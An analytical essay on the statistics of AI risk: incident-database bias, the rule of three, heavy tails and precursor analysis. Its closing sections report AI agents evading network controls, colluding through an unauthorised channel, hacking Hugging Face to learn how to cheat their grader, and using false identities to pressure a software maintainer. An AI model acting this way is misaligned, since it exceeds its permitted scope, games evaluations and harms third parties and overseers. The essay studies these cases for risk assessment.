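There is strong evidence that incident records favour visible harms, but weaker evidence that they favour mild ones. AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, so a harm that builds up over years rarely qualifies. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* gives the loss of critical thinking and global warming as examples. On an earlier version of the tracker's severity page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative noted that only one incident rated above negligible for direct environmental damage. A data centre's emissions do damage gradually and in combination with emissions from other sources, so there is no single event for a journalist to report.

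Mylius, who built the tracker's classifier, told Booth that the erosion of privacy and other rights is less obvious in any one incident but adds up to significant harm. This partly undercuts the case for setting priorities by frequency, because although many small losses can outweigh a large one, the smallest and most widely spread losses are the least likely to produce a high count.

The second half of the claim, that records favour mild harms, is doubtful. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to pick up acute, dramatic and novel events most reliably, particularly if the victims are English-speaking and have resources. Suppose that delivery robots cause 1,000 bruises and 10 deaths, and that the press covers one of the bruises and eight of the deaths. Deaths would then make up about 1% of the injuries but 89% of the database entries. Among harms that have already happened, the record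 may therefore exaggerate the proportion of severe ones.

Even severe incidents may not be reported in the news. Mengesha and colleagues note that governments may suppress reports of terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons. News outlets may also stop reporting a harm once it becomes common. Booth reports that recorded incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, which could mean that these harms became less common or that editors lost interest in them. For harms as widespread as non-consensual sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and platform data instead of incident counts.

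Companies can also keep the details of a failure to themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes threatened users after its launch in February 2023. Users' accounts made the behaviour public. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions behind it, so outsiders could count the incident but not learn much from it.

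Critics of incident counts can rely on a bias against harms that are diffuse, hidden or yet to happen, but not on a bias against severe harms as such. No adjustment of the counts can include harms that have yet to happen.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

How much this bias matters depends on what evidence policymakers require before they act. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, asks that risks meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue highly committal policy, as quoted by Casper and colleagues. The same year, opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, took a stricter position. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach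 based on empirical evidence.

A sensible reason to demand evidence is that restrictions on a useful technology have immediate drawbacks, which society accepts for nothing if the feared harm was never likely. But frequent harms easily meet a high standard of evidence, so a government that applies that standard to every risk will mostly regulate harms already recorded in incident databases.

Casper and colleagues object that this leads people to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers can more easily test whether a model insults a group of people than whether it describes them in subtly different terms. For an unprecedented risk, there is no direct evidence of the main harm until it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth mission, and Casper and colleagues consider the nine earlier successes one reason why engineers neglected safety warnings. They also note that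 the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades.

Casper and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation now, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such rules, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports.

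This removes much of the disagreement. The 2024 article, as quoted, sets its high standard only for highly committal policy, and a duty to register a model hardly qualifies. Casper and colleagues are less persuasive about the burden on developers. They dismiss the downside of registration as some unnecessary paperwork, which is fair, but an independent risk assessment is a bigger burden. They reply that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. That reply is more convincing for OpenAI or Google DeepMind than for a small company that only just crosses a regulatory threshold.

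Process rules help if a danger gives some warning that a regulator can detect and act on. If the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself, a government has to decide on substantive restrictions before it has that evidence. Some critics also object to weighing such events at all, on the grounds that nobody can put a meaningful probability on them.

One response is to accept more kinds of evidence. Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month of his veto. It accepts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with historical cases as evidence, alongside observed harm. Its simplest argument is that we can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. The report also cites ExxonMobil, whose researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy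 while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain.

Both examples are stronger than anything available for AI. Physicists understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate the effects, and climate scientists could compare their models with measured temperatures. The report acknowledges that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science. Its historical cases also have a selection problem, because the early warnings about tobacco, climate change and insecure internet protocols all proved right. Estimating how far to trust a warning about a new technology also requires looking at warnings that proved wrong, and the report doesn't examine any in comparable detail. The cases do establish that waiting for observed harm can be very damaging, which is enough to reject the view that only observed harm counts as evidence.

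*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* a few months after Casper and colleagues' paper. All 17 researchers who wrote the 2024 article contributed, along with three others. The paper argues that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as draw on it, and that expert disagreement about a risk can be a reason to speed up that work. This is close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for, whether or not it was meant as a reply.

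The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". The edition that the California report quotes warns that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. That edition listed scams, bias and privacy violations among the harms with established evidence, and AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among those for which evidence was still growing. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool for a large-scale cyberattack with minimal human intervention, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as the first documented case of its kind. A government that had waited for such a case before strengthening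 its defences would have acted late.

Some governments have since made incident reporting mandatory, which is the evidence-gathering measure closest to incident databases. The laws differ on whether harm must have occurred before a report is required. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, which succeeded the vetoed bill, also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls outside a test, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California regulators could therefore learn of a hazard before it causes harm. But the public may not, because neither law requires authorities to publish the reports, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. Unless that changes, people who rank AI risks using public databases will still rely mostly on news reports.

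## What does a record without a catastrophe say about the chance of one?

No single AI incident has killed a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so the count of sudden AI catastrophes on the expert panel's scale is zero. Incident databases miss most small harms but would almost certainly record a disaster of that size, so this count is more reliable than most of their others. It puts an upper limit on the plausible risk, but that limit is much higher than people tend to assume.

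### The rule of three

Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has not yet killed anyone. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave them a simple answer in 1983, in a medical article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

Suppose that each operation has a chance p of killing the patient, and that the operations are independent of one another. The chance of n operations without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

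(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 operations without a death, the risk per operation could still be as high as about 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this approximation to surgeons for n above 30. For ten operations it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

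It is easier to work with a yearly rate, r, for catastrophes, because they don't come in separate trials as operations do. If the rate is constant, the chance of T clean years is e^(−rT). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on r of about 3/T. After ten clean years, the bound is 0.30 a year. At that rate, the expected number of catastrophes in the next five years is 1.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%.

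Counting in smaller units doesn't improve the result. Suppose people have had a billion conversations with a chatbot and none led to a catastrophe. The upper bound on the risk is then 3 in a billion per conversation, which still allows three catastrophes if people have another billion conversations next year.

### Why the upper bound is not an estimate

The 78% is the highest five-year risk that ten years without a catastrophe fail to rule out at the 95% level, and the real risk could be anywhere below it. Ten years without a meteorite hitting the White House give the same upper bound of 0.30 a year, but we know from other evidence that such hits are extremely rare.

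The bound is a particular problem in rankings. In the invented example of the payment attack, a long outage would cost $100 billion. An analyst who multiplied this by 0.30 would get a loss of $30 billion a year, compared with $20 million for the recorded frauds. But the outage figure is a worst case, while the fraud figure is a central estimate. Any other imaginable $100 billion disaster would get the same $30 billion, however far-fetched. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule of three to compare options may mix methods in this way and reach incoherent conclusions.

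The same paper points out that combining several bounds makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose an analyst lists 20 kinds of AI catastrophe, none of which has happened in ten years. Each has an upper bound of 0.30 a year, so adding them gives an upper bound of six catastrophes a year. But because none of the 20 kinds happened in those ten years, the upper bound for the whole group is also 0.30 a year.

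### How far ten clean years should change a belief

The expert panel's average probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 was 21.5%. If we treat this as the chance of a single event over five years, it corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.048 a year. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 78.5%, and the chance of ten is 0.785 × 0.785, or about 62%. So even if the panel's estimate is right, ten years without a catastrophe would be more likely than not.

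Bayes's theorem shows how much such a record should change someone's mind. Suppose a person at first thinks it equally likely that the rate is 0.048 and that there is no risk at all. Ten years without a catastrophe are certain if there is no risk and have a 62% chance if the rate is 0.048. The probability the person gives to the 0.048 rate should therefore fall from 50% to 0.62 / (1 + 0.62), or 38%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

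| Yearly rate | Chance of a catastrophe in five years | Chance of ten clean years | Belief in this rate after ten clean years, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 78% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 39% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.048 | 21.5% | 62% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 90% | 48% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 99% | 50% |

A decade without a catastrophe is strong evidence against a rate of 0.30 a year, weak evidence against the panel's figure, and almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. Even that last rate would be alarming if the catastrophe killed millions.

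The clean record is no evidence for a high risk either. Every belief in the last column is at or below 50%, because a lower rate makes a clean record more likely. If the rate is constant, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year doesn't rise as years pass without one. People who think the risk is high need other evidence, such as tests of what AI systems can do.

The result also depends on the starting belief, and there is no neutral one. One standard way to express ignorance is to treat all yearly rates as equally plausible. After ten years without a catastrophe, that gives a 33% chance of one in the next five. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to low rates and yields 18% from the same record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* shows that supposedly uninformative starting beliefs can lead to conflicting advice. It recommends basing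 the starting belief on all the available information, and being candid rather than deliberately conservative.

Years without a catastrophe are data that count against very high estimates of the chance of one, but they can't confirm a figure like 21.5%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are therefore only partly right in their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote. They call it meaningless to estimate the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions.

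### Past years were not trials of the same thing

All these calculations assume a constant rate, which is doubtful for AI because the systems, their uses and the safeguards around them keep changing.

Growth in use alone can make the bound almost useless. Suppose use doubles every year and the risk per use stays the same. The last of the ten years then accounts for about half of all use so far, so if use doubles again, next year will contain about as much use as the previous ten combined. The upper bound on the expected number of catastrophes next year is then about 3, ten times the 0.30 that applies under constant conditions.

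New capabilities are a bigger problem, because the years before a capability existed may not count as evidence about the attacks it makes possible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, says the length of tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, and argues that insurers' statistical models will always lag behind. One of its examples is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. If a certain kind of catastrophic attack requires that ability and earlier models lacked it, the relevant record is about six months long. The rule of three then allows up to six such attacks a year, which is too high a limit to be useful.

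Changes can also lower the risk. The crash rate of driverless cars fell by about 43% in a year, and companies may similarly fix the faults that would have led to a catastrophe. An older record then overstates the current risk. Without evidence on capabilities and safeguards, nobody can tell from the years without a catastrophe whether the risk has risen or fallen overall.

The trials are also not independent. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments of the large models that other AI products build on. A million companies using the same model without trouble are not a million separate tests, because they might all share a defect that the same trigger would expose.

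### The space shuttle before Challenger

NASA had a clean record of this kind before the Challenger disaster in January 1986. The nine successful launches that Casper and colleagues mention were Challenger's own. The shuttle programme as a whole had flown 24 missions without losing a crew, and this number is more relevant because all the orbiters used the same type of booster rocket, the part that failed. By the rule of three, 24 clean flights are consistent with a risk of up to about 12% per flight.

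The physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA's internal estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

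The 24 successful flights could not show whether the engineers or the managers were right, because such a run was likely on either estimate, with a chance of 79% on the engineers' and 99.98% on the managers'. NASA would have needed about 300,000 successful flights to support the managers' figure by flights alone. The accident was much stronger evidence. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22% on the engineers' estimate and 0.025% on the managers', so a single disaster favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of almost 900.

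NASA could have estimated the risk before the disaster, because it had better evidence than its own short record. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. He wrote that special care might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Since each shuttle had two boosters, the risk per mission was twice as high. Earlier shuttle flights had also come back with damaged booster seals, and partial failures like these are also evidence of risk.

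Feynman also found that NASA's standards had gradually loosened, because officials treated surviving a known risk on one flight as a reason to accept it again. For one set of turbine blades in the main engines, the original rule required two sample engines to have run for twice the permitted time without failure. NASA eventually set the limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. The later flights therefore did not repeat the earlier ones under the same conditions. A clean record can increase the danger if people respond by relaxing their safeguards.

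### When the largest losses are not yet on record

The calculations above treat a catastrophe as a separate kind of event with its own rate. But some catastrophes would be extreme versions of harms already on record, such as a cyberattack that spreads much further than any before it. For these, analysts could try to estimate the chance of a huge loss from the sizes of the smaller ones.

How well this works depends on the tail of the distribution. A common model for heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. Losses above ten times a given size are 100 times rarer than losses above that size if α is 2, but only ten times rarer if α is 1.

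The typical largest loss among n incidents is the size we expect one of them to exceed. Solving n × (m/x)^α = 1 gives x = m × n^(1/α). If α is greater than 1, incidents above this size account for a share n^(1/α − 1) of expected loss. The table applies both formulas to 1,000 invented incidents with a minimum loss, m, of $10,000.

| Tail index α | Median loss | Average loss | Typical largest of 1,000 | Share of expected loss above the typical largest |
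|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,000 | $20,000 | $316,000 | 3% |
| 1.5 | $16,000 | $30,000 | $1 million | 10% |
| 1.1 | $19,000 | $110,000 | $5.3 million | 53% |

The median barely changes from row to row, so someone who studied typical incidents could hardly tell which row they were in. But if α is 1.1, more than half of the expected loss comes from incidents larger than any that a record of 1,000 would typically contain, so the average loss in the record would usually be far below the expected loss. If α is 2, such incidents account for only 3% of the expected loss, and the record is a good guide.

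If α is 1 or lower, the model has no finite average loss. Real losses are limited by how much there is to lose, so the tail has to end somewhere. The expected loss then depends mostly on where it ends, which the recorded incidents don't show.

### Has anyone measured the tail for AI?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of α for losses from AI incidents. It would be hard to derive one from the MIT tracker's severity labels because, as *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) explains, they are ordinal ratings, so "severe" is worse than "substantial" but not by any fixed multiple. Zhang and colleagues found a heavy tail in the number of news reports per incident in RiskNet. That shows how unevenly the press covers incidents, which may have little to do with how unevenly the harm is distributed.

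Researchers who need a distribution therefore borrow one. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests starting with data from a similar process without AI, such as conventional warehouse robots, and adding a small probability of an extreme failure. Experts choose that probability and the heaviness of the tail, and revise them as real data arrive. Because the tail is an assumption of the model, the model's results aren't evidence that AI losses are heavy-tailed. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compares its categories of loss from AI agents with about 10,000 public cyber incidents, but states that it does not estimate how often AI agents will cause claims.

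Some of the fields that researchers might borrow from have very heavy tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* reviews studies that estimate a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' losses from operational failures. Six of the eight lines of banking business had an index below 1, although only two were significantly below it.

A newer estimate for cyber events shows how uncertain such figures are. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find more than 150 events with several victims in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They measured the size of each event by its number of victims, not by money. Their best fit corresponds to a tail index of about 0.74, so an event ten times as large is only about 5.5 times rarer. They expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in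 their data, the attack on users of the file-transfer software MOVEit, about once every 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years. A lognormal distribution, which has a lighter tail, fitted the data about equally well.

None of these numbers should be applied to AI incidents in general. Many recorded incidents can do only limited harm, since a fraudster can't take more than the victim can pay or borrow, and an invented citation rarely ruins more than one court case. A defect in a widely used model could affect thousands of companies at once, which is a plausible cause of a heavy tail. But people react to a disaster while it is spreading. Henderson and colleagues give the example of the NotPetya cyberattack, during which companies that were still unaffected switched off their computers.

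Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Their warning is reasonable, but the worst incident on record would probably become more severe as incidents accumulated, even if the distribution of severity had not changed. With a tail exponent α of 1.5, the largest loss among eight times as many incidents is typically four times as big.

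Even with good data on losses, a precise estimate of α would take a long time. Its standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of large losses used. If 50 large losses gave an estimate of 1.3, the 95% interval would run from about 0.94 to 1.66. At the upper end, only 6% of the expected loss would come from incidents larger than the typical largest of 1,000, while at the lower end the expected loss would be infinite.

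### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Some researchers argue that a clean record is even less informative about the worst outcomes than the rule of three implies, because people can't find a disaster in their past that would have prevented them from existing. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named this effect and argues that it leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction.

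Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a volcanic supereruption with a 50% chance of occurring in a given period and a 10% chance that humanity survives it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 planets without an eruption. An eruption would therefore be on record on only 50 of the 550 planets with people left to study the past, or 1 in 11. The true chance, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as survival becomes less likely, and they conclude that history should give us no confidence at all about events that would certainly kill everyone.

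Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He accepts that survivors who already know the true chance of an eruption should expect to find unusually few in their past. But for survivors who don't know it, being alive is evidence that eruptions are rare, because long survival is much more likely if they are. In his analysis the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true chance.

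A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that the record covers eleven periods with one eruption, which humanity survived. If the true chance per period is 1 in 2, the probability of that record is

11 × (1/2 × 0.1) × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.05%.

If the true chance is 1 in 11, the probability is

11 × (1/11 × 0.1) × (10/11)¹⁰ = 3.9%.

The record is about 72 times as likely under the lower chance as under the higher one. The 10% chance of survival appears in both lines, so it cancels out, and the factor would be the same for eruptions that never killed anyone.

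Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. If an eruption had wiped out the Earthlings, she could have discovered it, so she has no blind spot. She would conclude from Earth's long survival that deadly eruptions are rare. The Earthlings have essentially the same evidence, so Thomas thinks they should conclude the same. He acknowledges that his analysis depends on contested choices about how people should reason from their own existence. Someone who takes human survival as given, rather than as evidence, can still conclude that there is an anthropic shadow. But it is hard to see why the Earthlings should ignore a fact that the Martian may use.

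Whoever is right, the argument applies to very few AI outcomes, because most would leave survivors who could record them. An attack that stopped a payment system or a pandemic that killed ten million people would leave billions of witnesses. A lasting dictatorship might censor its records, but the people living under it would still know it existed. Only human extinction, for example after a complete loss of control over AI systems, would leave nobody to notice. Ćirković and colleagues list AI among the human-made threats to humanity's survival, but they deal mainly with natural hazards, whose frequencies scientists infer from millions of years of geological traces.

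The record for AI is far too short for the dispute to matter much. Suppose again that a person gives equal odds to no risk and a rate of 0.048 a year, this time for extinction. Ten years of survival should lower the person's belief in that rate from 50% to 38% if Thomas is right, and leave it at 50% if Ćirković and colleagues are right.

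## Can small incidents warn of a large one?

A disaster usually requires several failures, and some of them can happen earlier without the others. Safety engineers call an event a precursor if it completes some of the steps towards a disaster before a remaining barrier stops it. For example, the shuttle flights that returned with damaged booster seals were precursors of the Challenger accident. The possibility of precursors weakens the argument that incident records can be ignored because the worst AI risks leave no incidents before the first disaster. That argument is true of the disaster itself, and people make it especially about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them.

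Most minor incidents are unrelated to any disaster, and only a small fraction are precursors to one. People who treat the unrelated ones as warnings can end up monitoring the wrong hazards.

### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich concluded in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. This is the best-known claim about small and large accidents, and it followed his work with around 1,500 organisations, according to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*. Safety managers usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many of them inferred that preventing the small accidents at the bottom would prevent major injuries.

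The ratio alone doesn't support that inference. Suppose a refinery has 300 accidents without injury in a year, of which 290 are slips and 10 are gas leaks, and only a gas leak can cause an explosion. If better flooring halves the number of slips, the total falls by 48%, but an explosion is as likely as before.

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reviews the criticisms of the triangle. Heinrich's original data no longer exist in a form others can check, and his categories were vague. One critic, Manuele, argued that deaths and severe injuries often occur without any minor events to warn of them. Some studies found that minor and severe accidents have different causes, while others found that they have the same ones. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the consultant Michael Taubitz says Heinrich's views constrain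 people trying to prevent rare, severe accidents, while the safety trainer Bob LoMastro thinks critics take the ratio too literally and miss the larger point.

Yorio and Moore then tested the idea on 27,446 American mines. They examined whether a mine's accidents in one year were associated with any death there the next year. Their data covered 2000 to 2012 and included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. The odds ratios in the table show how much one additional event multiplied the odds of a death in the following year. The last column adjusts for employee hours and the other three kinds of event.

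| Event | Number recorded | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Before the adjustment, every kind of event predicts deaths, largely because big mines have more accidents of every kind. After it, disabling injuries and events that injured nobody still help predict deaths, but the roughly 147,000 less severe injuries no longer add any clear information.

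The events without injury could still be serious, since US mines have to report unplanned explosions, roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes even if nobody is hurt. A roof that collapses into an empty tunnel could have killed someone, while most accidents that cut a hand could not. This would explain why an event with no injury might be a better warning than a minor injury, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The 95% intervals for the two lowest rows and for injuries with lost days all overlap, and an odds ratio of 1.02 means that ten additional events raise the odds of a death by only about 22%. There is stronger evidence that the number of minor injuries was a poor guide to deaths once the size of the mine was known.

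### The Texas City explosion

BP relied on such a count at its American refineries. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker.

The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and equipment faults, which can lead to explosions. BP had significantly reduced its personal injury rates and took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too. The panel found that this gave BP false confidence. It also warned, much as Feynman had after the Challenger accident, that time without a disaster can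 make people complacent.

Earlier incidents at the refinery were better warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the explosion and published its findings in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007). Operators had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while starting up a unit. The liquid escaped through a drum that vented into the open air, and an idling truck ignited the vapour. Flammable vapour was known to have escaped from the same drum eight times before, and the refinery had investigated only three of those releases. Liquid levels had also been abnormally high in almost every start-up since 2000, and BP had investigated none of those start-ups. In 2004 the refinery had a $30 million fire and two other accidents that killed three people.

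These events shared causes with the disaster, so BP could have learned from them. But the investigators knew that an explosion had followed. Other refineries may have had similar releases for years without an explosion, and nobody would have written a long report about them. The Texas City case shows that a disaster can have precursors that people ignore, but not how often such releases lead to an explosion.

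Someone who judges AI risk by the total number of incidents could repeat BP's mistake. The most common entries in the MIT tracker are frauds, in which AI tools do what the user intends, even if the developer did not intend that use. Loss of control would involve AI systems acting against their users' or developers' wishes. If banks halved the number of voice-cloning frauds, the total would fall sharply, but the chance of losing control of an AI system would probably not change.

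### How the US nuclear regulator analyses precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses precursors to estimate risk. It set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004). The programme mainly estimates the combined risk from all American nuclear plants, because any single plant has few precursors.

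Analysts start with the faults and events that plant operators report. For a sudden event such as a power cut, they calculate the probability of reactor core damage given that event. For a fault that lay undetected, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that the agency uses these probabilities to rank the events.

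*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers the 165 reports that reactor operators filed in 2024. The program counts a fault as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. Analysts dismissed 141 of the reports in an initial screening and examined the other 24 more closely. Nine of these qualified as precursors, as did one fault that inspectors had found and no operator had reported. In July 2024, one of the South Texas reactors lost its outside power supply, and the analysts put the probability of core damage, given that event, at 4 in a million.

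The most newsworthy events do not always qualify as accident precursors. In March 2024, a transformer fire forced a reactor at the Waterford plant to shut down. Given the fire, the probability of core damage was about 6 in a million, below the NRC's threshold of 18 in a million for sudden events at that plant. A failed gasket on an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant did qualify. A database built from news reports would probably have included the fire but not the gasket failure.

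The arithmetic behind precursor analysis is simple:

expected disasters a year = precursors a year × probability that all the remaining barriers fail, given a precursor.

Suppose that a group of power plants loses its outside electricity 20 times a year. A disaster then follows only if the backup generator fails, which happens 1 time in 10, and the emergency pump also fails, which happens 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the expected number of disasters is

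20 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years.

But the generator and the pump might stand in the same basement, so that a flood disables both. If the pump fails half the time once the generator has failed, the expected number is

20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 a year.

Both calculations have the same number of precursors, but the risk differs by a factor of 50. The risk depends on how likely the pump is to fail when the generator has already failed, which can be much higher than the pump's usual failure rate.

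Precursors also provide less extra evidence than their number suggests. In ten years there would be about 200 power cuts and 20 generator failures. If the pump worked all 20 times, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions would still be about 14%. With two generator failures a year, that allows up to 0.28 disasters a year. The rule of three gives a limit of 0.30 for ten years without a disaster, which is barely higher and requires no data on precursors.

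Precursor analysis lets engineers add other evidence about each barrier. They can run the pump a thousand times on a test bench and check the building plans to see whether a flood would reach both machines, which the bench test would not show.

Even among nuclear precursors, a simple count would be misleading. Hunter reports 74 of them from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk from all precursors. A regulator trying to prevent a meltdown would learn more from those two events than from the other 72.

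### AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and that no human directed the attack. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

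METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI along with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should each have been working alone, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been set tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they were looking for ways to cheat the program that scored their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this program worked. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but joined it anyway.

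The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report omits nothing important to its conclusions except where indicated. The main findings are credible because OpenAI's own account matches them and is unflattering to the company, but the figures are approximate.

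The attack on Hugging Face also had precursors. On 12 May an agent first left a message for other agents, and on 26 May an agent gained unauthorised internet access. One of OpenAI's internal teams noticed such behaviour in late May, but the people who later handled the security response didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing, and the attack began within a week. As at Texas City, the small incidents had the same causes as the large one, and the organisation did not investigate them fully until afterwards.

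OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training. In one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later. If so, a small incident such as cheating on a test can have the same cause as an attack on another company, whereas Heinrich's critics doubted that minor and serious injuries share causes.

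The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a separate case on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI had run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

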